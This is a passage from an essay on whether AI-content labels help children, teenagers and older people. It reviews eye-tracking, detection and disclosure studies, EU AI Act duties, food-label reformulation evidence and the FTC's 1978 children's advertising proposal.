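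The newsletter experiment also gives the defenders some support. If people think less of a news site when they believe its pictures are synthetic, then they care where a picture comes from, and they lose something when they get it wrong. In the experiment, more than 40% mistook a genuine photograph for an AI image.

This reply is reasonable, but labels can fail the standard it sets. A reader who sees "AI-generated" and decides that a true claim is false has learned how the content was made but is now wrong about the claim. The caption under the California picture also fell short if only one reader in nine learned anything from it.

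## What is known about AI labels for teenagers, children and older people

Nearly all the adults in those experiments could read a label, and most knew what AI was. Researchers have done much less work with teenagers, children and older people, the groups lawmakers worry about most. The most direct evidence comes from a small eye-tracking experiment with Chinese teenagers and a study of 13 families reading picture books. Most other studies measure something related, such as whether a seven-year-old can tell an AI-generated face from a photograph.

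### Sixty students in Henan

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tested AI labels on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in a county town in Henan, China. Each student looked at 12 social media posts while a device tracked their eyes. Under six of the posts, an AI bot had replied to a user. The other six were news posts with AI-generated pictures, three of which reported false news.

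One group of students saw no labels. A second saw simple ones, either "AI social bots" beside the bot's name or "Image is AI-generated" under the news post. A third saw more detailed labels. When these students moved the cursor over the bot's label, a box appeared with an explanation that a large language model produced the replies. Their label on the news posts also included a note that the AI had learned from many images and a request to judge the picture carefully.

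The table shows the groups' average ratings, apparently on a five-point scale.

| Rating | No label | Simple label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the bot | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.64 |
| Willingness to interact with the bot | 3.08 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Trust in the news post | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.57 |
| Willingness to share the news post | 3.00 | 2.82 | 2.83 |

Chen and colleagues found that the simple label raised trust in the bots by 0.65 points and lowered trust in the news by 0.55 points, after adjusting for differences between the groups, such as exam scores and internet experience. In interviews, students linked AI-generated news with exaggeration and took the label as a warning. Some felt that the label on the bots made it clear who they were dealing with.

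An account that admits to being a bot may seem more honest than one that leaves people guessing. These bots also only made friendly remarks, which gave people little reason to distrust them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of the Chinese public trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, so American teenagers might react differently. They also cite research suggesting that customers may be less likely to buy something when they know they are dealing with a chatbot, so people may respond very differently to the same label on a bot that sells than on one that makes small talk.

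Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that labels put teenagers on their guard. If a toy company ran a friendly bot, putting "AI" beside its name might make a 15-year-old more willing to chat with it.

### What a sample of 60 can show

Of the 60 students, 54 returned usable questionnaires. Judging by the published averages, 14 of them saw the simple labels and 19 saw none. A comparison that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for a label. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the "AI-generated" label had about a seventh of that effect on adults, which a study the size of the Chinese one would nearly always miss.

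Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large difference can be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues analysed two ratings from each student on every question, so their 108 ratings are weaker evidence than single ratings from 108 students would be.

The researchers compared the two kinds of label with no label on 12 ratings, making 24 comparisons. Five passed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, when chance alone would produce about one. The pattern is probably not all chance, but none of the individual figures deserves much weight. The weakest finding is that detailed labels made students less willing to share news. The raw averages for the detailed and simple labels are almost the same, the effect appears only after adjustment, and the paper's text and tables give different sizes for it (0.53 and 0.77).

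The differences between light and heavy internet users call for the same caution, because they come from statistical models with ten variables fitted to 54 students, and none of the 13 models as a whole did reliably better than chance. Light users who saw simple labels had more trust in AI generally afterwards, and this gain shrank as internet use rose. For heavy users, the extra sentence of explanation worked better than the simple label. This is plausible, since a newcomer may find "large language model" confusing.

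The experiment is more useful as a source of ideas to test on more people. One idea is that a label can raise or lower trust depending on what it is attached to, and another is that labels affect how people see other content. After seeing simple labels, students rated human-made content higher than the unlabelled group did (3.36 against 2.68). This resembles the implied authenticity effect, although the question was about human-made content in general, not particular unlabelled posts. In the interviews, students took unlabelled AI content for human work and were too suspicious of labelled content.

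The eye-tracking data suggest that the simple label made students look at news posts for longer (2.8 seconds on average, against 2.5 without a label), while the detailed label made them look for less time (2.3 seconds). Students told interviewers they wanted short, clear wording in an eye-catching place, not in the corner of the page. The EU's code suggests putting the label in the top right corner of a video.

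### Labels in picture books

Tests of AI labels on children under 13 are hard to find. The closest is *They all look mad with each other*, a study in which researchers watched 13 groups of parents and children aged 4 to 8 read and talk about stories with AI-generated pictures.

According to NC State (2025), most parents and children neither noticed nor used the AI labels in the stories, and several people found them distracting while reading. The parents preferred a clear notice on the cover, so that they could decide whether to buy the book. They cared more about whether a person had written the story than about who had drawn the pictures.

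With only thirteen families, the study can't show how common its findings are, and it was not an experiment with a comparison group. The stories weren't selling anything, so a family that ignored the labels may have lost nothing. But the conditions were about as good for a label as they could be. Unlike a four-year-old watching toy videos alone, the children sat next to an adult, looked at pages that didn't move, and could stop whenever they liked.

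The parents' preference for a cover label fits the argument that labels for small children are really for adults. An adult choosing a book has time to think, and the choice is theirs. A video feed has no cover, so the "AI" label on the toy video appears only once the video is playing.

### Telling AI from human work without a label

Labels would matter less if children could spot AI-generated content unaided. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested over video calls whether 37 American children aged 6 to 10 could do this. They showed the children that a teacher, Ms. Shelby, and a "SmartBot" could both write and make pictures. The children then decided which of the two had produced each of 128 short texts and pictures of objects, art and faces. A computer voice read the texts aloud so that weak readers could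 take part. The researchers told the children that exactly half of the items came from the SmartBot.

The children were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a group of 49 adults were right 59% of the time. Children did best with objects (54%) and worst with faces (43%). They scored below chance on faces because they tended to think the AI-generated ones were real people. The children leaned towards answering "human" even though they knew that half the items were AI-generated. This bias may be stronger online, where nobody tells them the proportions.

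Older children did no better than younger ones, and children with bigger vocabularies or stronger reasoning skills did no better either. Children who used devices more at home did worse (a correlation of −0.52). Langer and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have got used to AI-generated material, or that they may know AI from newer, more polished generators and so have mistaken the test's older, cruder images for human work. This is another reason to doubt that children who grow up with a technology will learn to recognise what it produces. The sample was small and mostly from well-off families, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

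The test used older generators, such as Google's Gemini 1.0, so children would probably find current images harder to judge. Several children justified their choices by pointing to blurry backgrounds or odd shadows, though these clues are disappearing. Another child, looking at a picture of burnt corn, reasoned that only a photograph could capture so much detail.

The best argument for labels on children's content is that a label children understood would give them new information. Six-year-olds usually don't know that a face is synthetic, whereas the adults Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied already knew they were talking to an AI. There is some evidence that young children care where information comes from and could use a label. Langer and colleagues cite studies in which preschoolers judged a computer by its past accuracy, and in which five- and six-year-olds sometimes preferred asking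 a person for facts to using the internet.

### What children think AI is

Even a child who can read "AI" has to know what it refers to. After the test, Langer and colleagues asked the children what the SmartBot was like:

| Question about the SmartBot | Children who said yes |
|---|---|
| Is it alive? | 5% |
| Does it have feelings? | 22% |
| Does it always give correct information? | 22% |
| Does it make decisions? | 49% |
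| Does it think for itself? | 49% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 51% |

Almost all the children knew that the SmartBot was not alive, but about half thought it made up its own mind. On the researchers' overall score for agency, which combines the last three questions with the one about correct information, the SmartBot scored about the same as the teacher (0.43 and 0.46 out of 1). The teacher's score is strangely low for a person, so some children may have misunderstood the questions.

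If half of children think that an AI chooses what to do, the label on the toy video could mislead them about who is responsible for it. A child could take "AI made this" to mean that the computer wanted to make a video about a toy, and still not know that a company ordered it. In Ali's experiments, hardly any five- or six-year-olds could say who makes television adverts, so an AI label may only give children of that age a wrong idea of who is responsible where they had none before.

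Large surveys provide more evidence about what older children do with AI than about how they understand it. EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed another 244 aged 13 to 17. In almost every country, older children used generative AI for clearly more purposes than younger ones, and nine- and ten-year-olds used it for very little. Some children and teenagers didn't use it because they knew too little about it.

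Children often described AI as more reliable than Wikipedia because its answers came quickly and seemed made for them. EU Kids Online found this especially among younger children and those with weaker digital skills, while more skilled children checked AI's answers against other sources. This finding seems to come mostly from the interviews, so "younger" may mean 13 rather than 9. For children who trust AI in this way, an "AI" label could make content seem more reliable. The label on the Chinese bots may have had a similar effect.

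In the interviews, some parents had a personal or professional interest in technology and could help their children interpret labels, but others were largely unaware of how their children used AI. The American parents in Langer and colleagues' study all said that their children had never used generative AI. Many of the children nevertheless mentioned AI in their explanations, even though the researchers had referred only to "the SmartBot".

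Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, asked children whether they had ever believed a fake or AI-generated news story. *Helping children navigate misinformation in the age of AI* (Freeman-Tayler, 2026) reports that 27% had and another 41% thought they had. These figures don't separate AI-generated stories from other false ones. They also leave out children who were fooled and never found out, which is probably more common when the fake is convincing.

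When children wanted to check something they had seen online, 59% turned to a trusted adult and 23% used AI. The first figure is encouraging for anyone who wants labels to start conversations between children and parents, but both figures describe children who already had a doubt. One 13-year-old boy, asked for examples of misleading content, mentioned people who claim to be testing products when they are really trying to sell them. He had recognised the persuasion in the kind of video that most of the Portuguese 8- to 12-year-olds took at face value, and an AI label would not have helped him do so.

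### Older people

Age affects both how older adults react to a label they have read and how much they need one. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels made no clear difference overall. Among the older half of their participants, however, a message labelled as written by AI moved opinions 3.1 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the same message labelled as written by a human expert. Among the younger half, there was no clear difference.

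This is weak evidence that labels protect older people. The average participant was about 40, so the "older" half included many people in their forties and fifties. When Gallegos and colleagues compared the AI label with no label, the comparison most relevant to a labelling law, the gap shrank to 1.4 points and could easily be due to chance. A test of whether the label's effect changes steadily with age fell just short of statistical significance.

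The need for labels seems clearer. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of real faces and AI-generated faces to 62 adults aged 18 to 37 and 94 aged 60 to 89, who rated how real each one looked while in a brain scanner. Both groups rated the fake faces as more real than the real ones, and the effect was stronger in the older group. This is probably because generators produce rather average faces, which people find familiar and easy to trust. The researchers had also removed fakes with obvious flaws, as a competent fraudster would.

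The scans showed less activity for fake faces in the anterior insula, a region that responds to untrustworthy faces, among other things. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a missing warning signal. If they are right, instinct is a poor guide to AI-generated faces at any age, and outside information, such as a label, can help more.

Earlier research on ordinary photo editing supports this. *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* tested 5,291 people in each of three age groups, and the oldest were the least accurate at spotting edits in pictures of everyday scenes. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026), which compares older adults with children, notes that few studies have examined whether older people can reliably recognise AI-generated images. Washburn and colleagues report that existing studies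 of deepfake videos show no consistent link with age, though some included few older people and none set out to compare age groups.

Older people may also not realise that they need help. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, a study of short health videos, older adults were confident that they could tell AI-generated presenters from real ones, but had no systematic way of doing so. One said, "Usually, I can tell if it's real or fake with just one look." Some had seen AI videos of talking animals and believed that AI still looked noticeably different. That belief is understandable, but it leaves them unprepared for a lifelike AI-generated doctor recommending a supplement. Exempting obvious fantasy from labels, as the EU does, has the same drawback if people learn to recognise only obvious fakes.

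### Cloned voices on the telephone

Older people are at particular risk from scams in which a caller imitates someone they know. Washburn and colleagues cite evidence that older adults have more trouble than younger adults detecting AI-generated voices. They also cite a survey in which 39% of people aged 65 or over had never heard of deepfakes.

AI labels can do almost nothing about a phone call in which a fraudster clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money. The fraudster is already breaking the law and won't disclose that the voice is synthetic, and there is no platform between the two people to add a notice. Labels elsewhere might help indirectly, if a grandmother who hears "this voice is AI-generated" on radio adverts learns that voices can be copied. They might also do harm, if she comes to expect a label and assumes that a caller without one is real. The studies above tested neither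 possibility.

An older woman who gets a call that sounds like her grandson can protect herself by hanging up and ringing him on his usual number. This works even if she can't tell whether the voice is real.

### People whom the experiments leave out

In its guidelines, the EU asks companies to make allowances for people with cognitive disabilities and people who read poorly, among others. We can learn very little about these two groups from the experiments on AI labels, largely because of who takes part.

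Gallegos and colleagues recruited participants through a website that pays people to take surveys. Of the 1,601 participants, 58% had at least a bachelor's degree and only about five (0.3%) had not finished high school. Everyone had to read a 100-word argument and pass an attention check that was a fairly tricky reading exercise, so people who struggle to read a label would have struggled to get into the study.

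Research on older people can have the same problem. Washburn and colleagues needed healthy volunteers for the scanner, so they excluded anyone who took medication for memory problems, had certain neurological conditions or did poorly on a test of mental functioning. Their older participants averaged 17 years of education, nearly two more than the younger ones. If these people found fake faces more convincing than real ones, people with early dementia may well be even more easily fooled, but that is a guess.

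A spoken label would be easy to test on people who read poorly, because Langer and colleagues already had a computer read their texts aloud. For people with cognitive disabilities, recall of the label would be the wrong measure, because someone might correctly repeat "AI-generated" without understanding what it implies.

A better test would measure whether people understand the labels, as Liebert's did for toy disclaimers. Researchers could show people "AI", "AI-generated" and "a computer made this person", then ask what each one meant and whether the person on the screen existed.

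### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

Chatbots raise the same questions over a longer period, because a user may talk to one every day for months. The EU's call for periodic reminders and California's rule requiring them every three hours for minors assume either that users forget they are talking to an AI, or that reminding them will weaken the chatbot's influence on them.

There isn't much evidence for the first assumption. If 95% of children aged 6 to 10 already know that the SmartBot isn't alive, most of them learn nothing new from a reminder. About half of them are wrong about whether it thinks for itself and chooses what to do, and "I am an AI" doesn't correct that. A notice that the chatbot "is a program that a company built to keep you talking" would be closer to what children don't know. But the children answered a question about a character in a short game, and a ten-year-old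 who confides in a chatbot every night may come to feel differently about it.

The closest test of whether reminders loosen a chatbot's hold on users is Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with adults, in which a constant "AI, not human" banner had no detectable effect during one conversation. A brief notice every three hours therefore seems unlikely to do much more. A reminder that interrupts might work differently, because it makes the user stop for a moment. California's version also suggests taking a break, which gives a child a specific action to take.

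In Henan, the simple label made students more willing to interact with the bots. One student told Chen and colleagues that it didn't matter whether a person or a robot replied, as long as the reply was pleasing. Such a user's attachment doesn't depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person, so a label that corrects that mistake won't weaken it.

Reminders could also hurt the people they are meant to protect. EU Kids Online found that some children turn to chatbots for company when they are lonely or worried, and that 15% had used generative AI for advice on health and fitness or to share their worries and get support. A lonely 14-year-old who describes being bullied and is then told that nobody is there learns nothing useful and may feel more alone. Some of the Chinese students felt a mild form of this. One said that having "only robots" respond made the experience worse, and another thought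 that a disclosed AI couldn't offer a sense of belonging.

However, some discomfort from labels may be useful if it leads a child to talk to a friend or parent instead. Chen and colleagues mention press reports of chatbots that fostered addictive use or encouraged self-harm, and warn teachers about excessive trust in them. A company that never reminds users they are talking to an AI has every reason to let their attachment grow. The argument that labels harm isolated users so far rests on a few remarks from students who were looking at bots' replies to strangers rather than talking to a companion of their own.

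The two sides could both be right about different children. A reminder might prompt a child with friends to put the phone down, but make a child without friends feel worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow companion-chatbot users for months, randomly assign some of them to receive reminders, and measure loneliness and contact with other people as well as time spent on the app. They would need to analyse the most isolated users separately, because an average across all users could hide harm to them. The timing of a reminder may matter as much as its wording. A reminder sent on a timer can arrive during a conversation about self-harm, when a child needs the name of someone to call.

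## Who carries responsibility once a label is required

A company meets California's rule on reminders if it tells a 14-year-old every three hours that its chatbot isn't human, whether or not the reminders help the child. Critics often say that labels shift responsibility from companies to their audiences. They could mean that the law leaves audiences to do most of the work of protecting themselves, that companies can use labels to excuse harmful content, or that companies try harder to persuade people once they have disclosed something. The evidence for each claim is different. Defenders of labels reply that having to disclose something can also make companies behave better.

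### Who has to do what

The European Commission explains in its guidelines how the AI Act's transparency rules divide responsibility. The table applies this division to the toy video, which a toy company ordered and a video channel made.

| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that provides the video generator | Put a machine-readable mark in the file and supply a way to detect it |
| Channel that made the video | Add a label that people can see or hear |
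| Toy company that ordered it | None, if it left the channel to decide whether and how to use AI |
| Platform that hosts it | None, though the Commission strongly encourages it to keep marks and labels in place |
| Parent who reposts it | None |
| Child who watches it | None |

A company that decides to use AI and controls how it is used counts as a deployer, even if freelancers operate the software. A company that commissions an advert but makes no decisions about the agency's use of AI does not. This gives advertisers a small reason not to ask about AI. A toy company that asks for a video with an AI-generated boy may have to make sure the video is labelled, but it has no such duty if it only asks for a cheap video and doesn't ask how it will be made.

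A platform that only distributes other people's videos isn't a deployer either, and labelling them doesn't make it one. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap for the largest platforms, including YouTube. They must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and one of the measures the Act lists is a prominent marking on realistic fakes, whatever tool produced them. But a platform could choose other measures instead.

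Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the transparency rules can complain to the national authority, which can also act on its own initiative. A parent could complain about an unlabelled video on a child's behalf, but would first have to realise that AI made it, so the people the video fools completely are the least likely to report it.

The AI Act gave the channel a new duty, so labelling rules have not taken legal responsibility away from companies. But the duty covers only the label. The channel has to make the label easy for children to understand, and the Commission also expects it to take reasonable steps, such as contract terms with distributors, so that viewers still see the label wherever the video is shown. Nobody has to make sure that a child can use the information, so that is left to the child or to a parent who happens to be in the room.

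### Whether a label excuses the content

Under Recital 137 of the AI Act, complying with the transparency rules does not make an AI system or its output lawful. The Commission says that if someone reports a labelled image as possible child sexual abuse material or a breach of trademark, whoever judges it must apply the ordinary law regardless of the label. It adds that the labelling duty does not permit misleading advertising.

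The ordinary law covering the toy video is mainly the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under it, courts usually ask how an advert would affect an average consumer. If a company aims the advert at a particular group, they consider an average member of that group instead. They do the same if the company could have foreseen that the advert was likely to distort the decisions only of people who are especially vulnerable because of their age, an infirmity or credulity. A court would then have to ask how an average six-year-old would understand the toy video, and the letters "AI" should count only as far as such a child understands them.

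The directive also requires companies to reveal that a message is commercial unless this is clear from the context, and an "AI" label doesn't reveal it. The directive bans adverts that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. This ban applies in all circumstances, so if the boy in the video shouted "Ask your mum to get you one!", no notice could make the advert lawful. The directive covers the toy company as well as a channel acting on its behalf, so a company that avoided the labelling duty by not asking about AI could still be liable for the advert.

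A label could still affect the outcome of some cases. Suppose a parent complained that the video passed the boy off as a real child who loved the toy. The Commission writes that labels should not influence decisions about whether content is illegal, but it also wants authorities to apply the ordinary rules. Under those rules, whether an advert is misleading depends on its whole presentation, which includes the label. The label might be a good answer to the complaint if the audience were adults, but it should be a poor one if they were preschoolers.

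The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary toy advert would probably not reach that threshold, but a companion chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm might. The ban makes no exception for systems that disclose that they are AI.

A company that follows the EU's labelling code can't be certain that it has met the transparency rules. In their section for companies that provide AI generators, Bontcheva and colleagues state that signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

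A label therefore does not excuse the content under EU law, but the people who make the videos might still behave as though it did.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict

The best-known evidence that disclosure can make people behave worse is an experiment on conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued that telling people about an adviser's conflict can leave them with worse advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the details.

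The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and asked some of them to estimate the value of six jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and gave each estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and the rest earned more if it was too high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. For some of this second group, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

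The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table shows the average results for each jar.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high estimates, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
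| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated much more when the estimator knew about it, suggesting values $7.10 above what they privately thought the jar was worth, compared with $3.32 when the estimator didn't know. Estimators who read the note trusted the advice less, and the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by about $2.50. But the suggestions had risen by $4, so the extra caution didn't make up for the extra exaggeration.

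The note's harm to estimators is less clear than its effect on advisers. With the note, average estimates were almost exactly right, and no further from the truth than without it, because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice happened to offset this. But individual estimates were more scattered, so the typical error grew. The differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

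Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration: advisers expect people to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate. The other is moral licensing: advisers feel they have given fair warning and may now look after themselves. In follow-up studies, some advisers did exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, while a smaller group held back for fear of seeming absurd. People also judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

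### Later experiments

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tried a more realistic version, in which people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand, and each worked with the same estimator for four rounds. Estimators again earned less when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. The behavioural scientist Sunita Sah repeated the main study in 2019 and also found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing. But she found little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimates or made them less accurate.

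Other experiments have not found the effect. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), advisers deceived people equally often with and without disclosure, and did not think deception more acceptable after disclosing. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) may explain some of the disagreement. In its experiments, disclosure reminded advisers of what people in their position normally do. Their advice became less biased if they thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased if they thought it was to look after themselves.

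It is reasonable to conclude that disclosure sometimes, but not always, makes advisers more biased. Applying this to AI labels is a bigger step. An AI label reveals only how a video was made, while a conflict-of-interest disclosure reveals a motive, so the people running a channel have less reason to feel morally licensed by the label. Moral licensing also affects only people whose conscience was holding them back. A doctor has professional duties to a patient, and a YouTuber may feel some loyalty to young fans, but the people behind an anonymous channel that publishes thousands of AI videos a month probably aren't holding back for young viewers' sake.

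Researchers could test this claim fairly easily by comparing toy-video channels that began labelling their output in August 2026 with similar channels that the rules don't cover. If licensing occurs, the labelled videos should become pushier, for example with more close-ups of the product or more appeals to children to ask a parent for it.

### When a disclosure makes it harder to refuse

A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some people then received advice from someone who would win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse die. When the adviser recommended the worse die, 52% of people who didn't know about the adviser's interest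 took it, compared with 81% of those who did.

The disclosure made people trust the advice less, as it should. But they also felt uncomfortable turning it down, partly because refusing would look like an accusation and partly because they now knew the adviser hoped for a prize. This pressure to accept was much weaker when a third party disclosed the prize privately, and when people could choose out of the adviser's sight or after time to think.

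Children who feel that a YouTuber is their friend might respond in the same way. "I get paid if you buy this" may sound to a seven-year-old like a friend asking for help. The fish-stick and Fanta experiments did not measure this, and the pressure should be weaker when a child is watching a tablet than when they are face to face with the YouTuber. Still, this is a reason for the platform to deliver the notice instead of the person on the screen. A company can make an AI-generated boy say whatever it likes, including that he'd be sad if nobody bought the toy.

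Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that disclosure protects "the inexperienced and vulnerable", who have few chances to learn how to adjust for bias. They also think people deserve accurate information, so disclosure is worth having even where it changes little.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in their 2011 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and in a later book, that lawmakers should largely stop relying on required notices, from mortgage papers to medical consent forms. For a notice to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step is difficult, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider think notices fail so regularly that better drafting won't fix them.

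They also argue that notices accumulate. Lawmakers consider each new one alone, and each seems short and harmless, but people face them all together and can attend to only a few. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the government little, offends hardly anyone and looks like action. Such a rule can also take the place of a stronger one, or help a company that has made the required disclosure avoid blame.

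Much of this fits AI labels for children. One example is the number of steps a six-year-old would have to complete. The argument about accumulation applies to a feed in which video after video is labelled "AI". There is also a real danger that labels will displace stronger rules, and Fairplay makes the same complaint about YouTube's labels.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about length is most convincing for documents that run to many pages, and it fits less well for an AI icon that takes a second to read. Short labels on misleading pictures did lower adults' belief in them, so labels don't always fail. The claim that notices replace better rules is a prediction about politics, and the EU is a partial counterexample because it has both labelling rules and consumer law that still protects children. To show that labels had displaced stronger measures, a critic would need a case in which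 lawmakers dropped one because a label was available.

### Companies that change the product

The strongest reply to these critics is that a label can work even if hardly anyone reads it, because the company that has to print it may change what it sells. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures do some good, they more often do so by changing companies' behaviour than by changing consumers' behaviour.

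Food labels are the usual example. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labelling was associated with an 8.9% fall in the sodium in products and a 64.3% fall in artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Consumers' diets changed much less than the trans fat content of products. For example, people took in 6.6% fewer calories and 10.6% less fat.

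The figure for trans fat comes from only three studies, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 37.5% and 91.1%. The fall also can't be attributed to labels alone, because trans fat was getting a lot of bad publicity in those years and New York City was banning it from restaurants. And it doesn't prove that consumers ignored the labels, since manufacturers may have reduced trans fat because they expected customers to read them.

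Companies didn't improve everything they had to label. According to Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), the same analysis found no significant change in the calories, sugar or saturated fat in products, although few studies had measured these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, suggested that companies find it easier to take out an additive than something that occurs naturally in the food. A manufacturer can replace trans fat without customers noticing, but cutting the sugar in a biscuit changes its taste.

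Warning labels seem to have a wider effect. Since October 2020, Mexico has required black octagons on packaged food with too much sugar, salt or fat, or too many calories. In *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*, Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,000 of the best-selling products. Among instant foods such as soups and noodles, the share over at least one limit fell from 77.8% in 2016–17 to 52.6% in early 2021. Among breads and cereals, the share with too much salt fell by 63 percentage points.

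Salgado and colleagues compared the same market before and after the rule, without another country as a control, so some of the change might have happened anyway. Mexico was also about to ban advertising to children on the packaging of any product that carried a warning, which gave companies another reason to avoid the warnings. Still, the fall is large, and most of it came after the labels took effect. Chile and Peru also saw fewer products above the limits after introducing similar labels.

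How a label is worded affects whether companies respond. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 review, distinguishes labels that judge a food, such as traffic lights, from labels that only give figures. All but one of the studies of the first kind found that companies changed their products. The two studies of labels that only gave figures found no effect.

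### What an AI label would push a toy company to change

An AI label gives a fact but no judgement, and labels of that kind had no effect in the food studies. Some people still treat "AI" as a warning. The trade report that AI disclosures cut clicks on adverts suggests that companies might pay something to avoid the label, depending on how much AI saves them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI version of the toy video costs €500 and filming a real child costs €10,000. If the company expects €200,000 in profit from the toys the video sells, filming the child makes financial sense once the label would reduce that profit by more than €9,500, or 4.75%. A small channel that expects €10,000 from a video would need to lose more than 95% of it before filming made sense. Labels may therefore discourage large advertisers with a brand to protect from using AI, but they are unlikely to deter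 channels that publish thousands of cheap videos.

Even where the incentive works, it may not help children much. Removing trans fat makes a biscuit healthier because the trans fat was harmful, but a toy advert made without AI still tries to persuade children. If the company films a real boy, he has to spend the day performing for a camera. If it uses talking mice instead, it avoids the label in the EU and the advert sells just as well. Food companies in Chile similarly adjusted products to sit close to the limits that trigger a warning.

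The incentive could help in one way. A company that doesn't want an "AI" label on a realistic child might make the character obviously unreal, and children would then be less likely to mistake its gasp for a real recommendation. But a five-year-old can be just as fond of a cartoon mouse as of a realistic child.

A notice about payment would give channels a more useful reason to change. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which people estimated the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure again backfired, and their advice was too high by about 92 dots instead of 29. In a second experiment, advisers could turn the conflict down, and 33% accepted it when they had to disclose it, compared with 63% when they didn't. Advice was much less biased as a result, and 35% of the people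 they advised got the answer right, compared with 14% without disclosure.

This suggests that a children's channel might accept fewer toy sponsorships if its videos had to open with "A toy company paid for this". But the sums in the experiment were at most $10, and most advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave an ethical reason. A channel that depends on sponsorship has far more to lose by refusing, and six-year-old viewers are unlikely to make the people who run it feel embarrassed about accepting. The pressure would have to come from parents or other people who understand the notice.

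## Protections that do not depend on the audience's understanding

A notice that a toy company paid for a video helps only if somebody sees it, understands it and cares. Other rules keep the advert off the screen or out of the feed, or make a company pay for the damage afterwards, so a four-year-old who can't read benefits as much as anyone. These rules have drawbacks, though, and the most thorough attempt to write one for young children, in the United States in the 1970s, failed.

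### The American attempt, 1978 to 1981

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and misleading advertising in the United States, proposed banning television adverts for any product if a significant share of the audience was too young to understand that adverts are meant to sell. It also proposed banning adverts to older children for the foods worst for their teeth, and making companies that sold other sugary foods pay for health messages. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) gives a detailed account of what followed. Beales, who by 2004 was running the agency's consumer protection bureau, thought the proposal was a serious mistake.

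By 1981 the FTC had received more than 60,000 pages of comments, and its staff accepted the proposal's main premise, concluding that children of six and under can't understand and evaluate an advert's persuasive message. In 1978 they had drawn the line at eight. They rejected notices as a remedy for this age group, because a child who can't understand an advert can't understand a notice about it either. But they recommended dropping the proposed ban, because they couldn't find a workable way to decide which adverts it should cover.

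The staff defined young children as those aged two to six, and looked at what would happen if the ban applied to programmes where they made up a given share of viewers. At a threshold of 50%, or even 30%, it would have covered only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. At 20% it would have covered 24, most of them on weekend mornings. But only 13% of young children's viewing took place on weekend mornings, so even a complete ban at those times would have left about seven-eighths of it unaffected. Up to 80% of the people watching the 24 programmes would also have been too old for the ban's reasoning to apply.

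A lower threshold would have reached more of what young children watched, but it would also have restricted adverts shown to audiences with almost no young children in them. A ban based on audience share would also have hurt the programmes best at attracting young children, since adverts paid for them. The staff tried defining the ban by the content of the advert or programme instead, but that didn't work either, because five-year-olds and nine-year-olds liked the same things.

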